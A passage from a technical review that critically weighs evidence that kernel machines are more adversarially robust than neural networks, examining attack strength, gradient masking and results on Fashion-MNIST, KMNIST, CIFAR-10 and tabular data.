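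On digits, the narrow Gaussian SVM has four times the distance of the linear SVM. On photographs, the ranking of the classifiers nearly disappears, and all their distances are small compared with 0.39, the distance between an average photograph and the nearest one in the other class.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute the robustness ranking on digits to flexibility, but the classifiers also differ in accuracy. The linear SVM makes 14 times as many test errors as the SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel. The attack is also biased towards the flexible models. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty on the score. This is easy for a linear classifier, but for the others the attack can stop at a poor local solution and overestimate the distance.

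They also measured the distances on training images, which favours narrow kernels. A very narrow kernel machine resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps its label for a training image until the image has moved at least half the distance to the nearest training image of the other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier's average distance on these images would therefore be at least 0.36 for digits and 0.19 for photographs, more than that of any SVM in the table. This is weak evidence of robustness on new images, which a nearest-neighbour classifier may misclassify even without an attack.

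The noise results are more reliable because they involve no search. For a flat boundary, the ratio of this noise to the minimal distortion should be about √d/2.33, or 12 for these digits and 24 for the photographs. The measured ratios are 10 to 12 for the linear and polynomial SVMs on digits and 22 to 25 on photographs. Noise therefore ranks these three digit models in the same order as the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon.

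An evaluator can roughly check attacks across model families by comparing each model's adversarial distance with the amount of noise that changes its label. If one model has three times the adversarial distance of another but changes its label under the same amount of noise, the attack on the first model may have failed. The check assumes roughly flat decision boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues left out the Gaussian SVMs because these classifiers often assign one class to small pockets of the input space and the other class to the rest, so noise of any size may almost never change the label of an input in the second class.

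Their test of convolutional networks controls better for clean accuracy. They stopped training early where necessary so that networks with one, two and three hidden layers all had about 35% error on CIFAR-10. Going from one layer to two clearly increased the average distance, while a third layer added little. The number of filters in a one-layer network had little effect. Architecture can therefore affect measured robustness even when accuracy is similar, although stopping early may itself change the decision boundary.

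### Kernel machines against networks on small images

The comparison by Yadav and colleagues is much larger. Its main part covers three sets of 28 by 28 greyscale images with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, a reconstructed and extended version of MNIST. For each model and budget, they ran PGD with 100 steps and APGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table shows accuracy under l-infinity attacks, with budgets in units of 1/255. WideResNet is a far larger convolutional network than LeNet.

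| Model | Fashion: 0 | 8 | 20 | KMNIST: 0 | 8 | 20 | QMNIST: 0 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 75.9% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 79.7% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | – | – | – |
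| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | – | – | – |

The kernel machines lead on all three datasets at a budget of 20/255. On Fashion-MNIST they already lead by at least about 40 points at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy as LeNet in two cases. But WideResNet has the highest accuracy in the table on KMNIST and QMNIST at 8/255. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the kernel machines' advantage over LeNet extends to larger networks, but on KMNIST and QMNIST this is true only at the larger budgets.

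The kernel machines are also less accurate on unmodified images. On KMNIST, Laplacian ridge regression makes more errors than LeNet on these images but fewer under attacks of strength 20/255, so it makes fewer errors overall only if such attacks affect more than about 19% of its inputs.

Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel keeps 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, while an adversarially trained LeNet keeps 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network keeps 20.1%. But it has lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On Fashion-MNIST, its clean accuracy is 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet.

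The comparison at 40/255 puts the two networks at a disadvantage, because Yadav and colleagues trained them against attacks of only 16/255. Networks trained against larger attacks can resist them. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST at 0.3, or about 76/255, keeps roughly 88% accuracy against attacks of that size. KMNIST is a different task, but the MNIST result shows that adversarial training can handle attacks of 40/255 on small images of handwriting.

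The kernel family cannot explain the result by itself either. Gaussian kernel ridge regression computes a score of the same form but keeps only 12.5% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255. The gap between the two Gaussian models is 61 points, larger than the gap between the logistic model and the adversarially trained LeNet. The two Gaussian models differ in loss, training procedure and possibly kernel width, any of which could change the decision boundary or the success of the attack.

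Yadav and colleagues also compared distances image by image, finding each one by bisection on the budget. For Fashion-MNIST, they used 388 images that every model classified correctly, which removes the difference in clean accuracy. For the median image, Gaussian logistic regression had a larger measured distance than the adversarially trained fully connected network. On KMNIST, the median ratio of its distance to that of each adversarially trained network was nearly two. A stronger attack might find smaller distances for any of these models.

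### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

The gains are small or absent on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five, by at most about 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under l2 attacks and better under l-infinity attacks. In the paragraph reporting these results, however, the paper also describes the kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network.

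Results on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, suggest that part of an ordinary kernel machine's robustness may come from ignoring fine detail that a more accurate model needs. A recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that repeatedly learns which directions in the input matter and stretches its distances along them. With a Gaussian kernel, this feature learning raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under attacks of size 8/255, the ordinary kernel machine kept 34.4% and the feature-learning version 21.3%.

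The results on tabular data are mixed. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that has to produce valid records, since a change to one column can contradict another. The accuracies below are for a budget of 0.03, after the attack has repaired invalid records.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, clean | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
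| Phishing websites, attacked | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank marketing, clean | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Bank marketing, attacked | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Adult income, clean | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Adult income, attacked | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

One kernel model beats the network on the first dataset and the other beats it on the second, but neither does on Adult. The Adult result may reflect poor fit more than poor robustness. About three quarters of the records in the standard Adult data belong to the lower-income class, so kernel ridge regression does worse than always guessing that class.

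Yadav and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on records that satisfy the validity rules, so the figures cover different records for different models. On Bank Marketing, kernel ridge regression reaches 91.9% at a budget of 0.075 before the repair step, which is higher than its clean accuracy. A fairer table would include every record and count an attack as failed if it did not produce a valid change.

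Earlier work also counts against a general advantage for kernels. In an MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) concludes that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels and found neither robust. They respond that a Gaussian kernel is robust when properly tuned. That could be true, but a narrower kernel width can also make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary, so higher measured robustness after tuning does not refute Wang.

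Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel machines whose kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's architecture. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses this connection to study why networks are fragile. A kernel machine that can reproduce a network's predictions can also reproduce the network's adversarial examples, so a claim about the robustness of kernel classifiers has to specify the kernel.

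### Adversarial training for a kernel machine

Ordinary SVM regularisation protects against disturbances that share one total budget, whereas an attacker can change every image by ε. Yadav and colleagues propose a training method that gives each image its own budget. For two classes and the logistic loss, they minimise

Σᵢ [ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(xᵢ))) + ε·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)·‖f‖²

The last term limits how sharply the score can vary. The middle term follows from the distance formula for linear classifiers. If the score is roughly linear near xᵢ, a change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, and the logistic loss rises by no more than the margin falls.

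Because the objective contains gradients, the solution has a weight for each pixel of each training image, in addition to the one weight per image in an ordinary kernel machine. With 60,000 images and ten classes, a direct version would have about 471 million weights. A restricted form cuts this to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm may not find the best solution. The method also needs a kernel that can be differentiated twice, which excludes the Laplacian kernel.

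On KMNIST, the resulting Gaussian model has 88.4% clean accuracy, which falls to 86.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 82.4% at 20/255. Training a ten-class model on Fashion-MNIST took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet. With two classes, training took about 15 minutes.

These accuracies need an especially careful check. Yadav and colleagues chose this model's kernel width partly for its measured robustness, but chose the ordinary models by clean accuracy alone. The training objective also assumes that the score is linear over the whole budget, as a single gradient-sign step does. Neural networks trained against single steps can learn to resist only those steps and still fail under PGD. The kernel model's high accuracy under PGD rules out that failure, but small gradients at the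 training images do not prove that the boundary is far away.

### Do more random features help?

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derive an exact formula for the error of a random-feature model under attack. The model is a two-layer network that predicts a number instead of a class. Its first-layer weights are random, and adversarial training sets only the second layer. The inputs are Gaussian, the true answer is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the attacker can change each input by at most ε in l2 norm. The formula holds in the limit where the number of features, the input dimension and the number of training examples all grow in proportion.

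The error is lowest with infinitely many features when there is no attacker, but adding features generally increases the error when there is one. When ε is 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse than always predicting zero, however many features it has. An attack of that size is very large for this task. The true answer has a standard deviation of 1 before noise, and the attacker can shift the true function's prediction by 1, so even the true function does no better than predicting zero.

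Yadav and colleagues found the opposite trend for Gaussian random-feature classifiers, whose robust accuracy rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10,000 to 60,000. They think this casts doubt on whether the theory holds in practice. But their classifiers used ordinary training and different features, and were tested on real images against an l-infinity attacker. With about 60,000 training images, they also had at most about one feature per image, while the theory's error peaks occur above that ratio. The experiment shows that the theory does not predict the behaviour of these classifiers, which it never covered. The Laplacian versions do not help settle the question, because SPSA revealed gradient masking in them.

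### Testing the central claim

Yadav and colleagues claim that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks. The judgements below are this report's own, based on the paper's methods and numbers.

The check for gradient masking was weak. SPSA used 16 random directions per estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. For a linear score on a 784-pixel image, the resulting estimates have a cosine similarity with the true gradient of only 0.14 and 0.20. The Laplacian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255 had 69.2% accuracy under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD. If PGD had worked badly and reduced accuracy only to 60%, SPSA would still have looked weaker, and the model would have passed. The check can detect extreme masking, as it did for the Laplacian random features, but it can miss an error of tens of percentage points in the accuracy measured under PGD.

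Yadav and colleagues report no SPSA accuracy for the most striking result, the 73.4% accuracy that Gaussian logistic regression kept on KMNIST. They do report SPSA accuracies for this model on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, its accuracy was 6 points higher under SPSA than under PGD, compared with 12 to 14 points higher for Laplacian ridge regression and the Laplacian SVM. The smaller gap could mean that 32 directions made SPSA stronger, or that PGD was less effective on Gaussian logistic regression.

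The white-box attacks used only the cross-entropy loss. Yadav and colleagues call one of them AutoAttack, but they ran only its cross-entropy version of APGD, without the DLR loss or Square Attack. Cross-entropy attacks can fail when a network's probabilities saturate, which would make the networks look more robust than they are and understate the kernels' advantage.

Kernel ridge regression is usually trained to give the correct class a score of 1 and the other nine a score of 0. Softmax turns those scores into a probability of 0.23 for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the others. The cross-entropy gradient then pushes up the scores of all nine wrong classes equally, although the attacker needs only one of them to exceed the correct class's score. A margin attack concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class and could lower the accuracy considerably. With two classes there is only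 one wrong class, so both objectives give the same gradient signs unless the probabilities saturate. The results for pairs of classes therefore avoid this weakness.

Yadav and colleagues ran no label-only attack, which is the most serious gap for Gaussian kernels. They acknowledge that attacks designed for networks might overstate the kernels' robustness, but think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. A smooth surface can still lead an attack away from the boundary, as it does for both PGD and SPSA in the earlier example with two training points. Yadav and colleagues' adversarially trained ten-class model has a Gaussian kernel of width 2. If they measure distances on pixels from 0 to 1, this corresponds to γ = 0.125, the setting at which the success rate of Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack on 1s fell to 36%.

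Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. LeNet's 0.2% on Fashion-MNIST at 20/255 therefore proves that LeNet is fragile, but a stronger attack might also lower the 30.4% for Laplacian ridge regression. No evidence yet shows that the gap would remain under a stronger attack, so the kernel machine has not been shown to be more robust.

Even so, Laplacian kernel machines are probably more robust than ordinarily trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, though the size of the advantage is much less certain. The accuracy gap at 8/255 is about 40 points, clean accuracies are close, and the same pattern appears in most two-class comparisons, where the choice of objective matters less. PGD also brings the accuracy of Laplacian ridge regression and the Laplacian SVM below 5% at 40/255, so their gradients do give the attack useful information.

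On KMNIST and QMNIST, the kernel machines' measured accuracy falls more slowly than the networks' as the perturbation grows, and overtakes it somewhere above 8/255. This does not establish that Gaussian logistic regression beats adversarial training in general, because the comparison uses a budget 2.5 times the one used to train the networks, and attacks that are poorly suited to Gaussian kernels. Nor does it establish that kernel machines as a family are more robust, given the results on CIFAR-10 and Adult and the large differences between kernel machines with the same kernel.

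A better test would take little compute. An evaluator could take 500 KMNIST images that all the models classify correctly, run APGD on the margin, and then run HopSkipJump starting from the nearest training images of other classes. At 5,000 queries per image, this is 2.5 million queries. Each query compares an image with up to 60,000 training images, so the attack takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in well under a minute if it processes the images in batches. If the median distance for Gaussian logistic regression were still nearly twice that of the adversarially trained networks, the result would be much more convincing.
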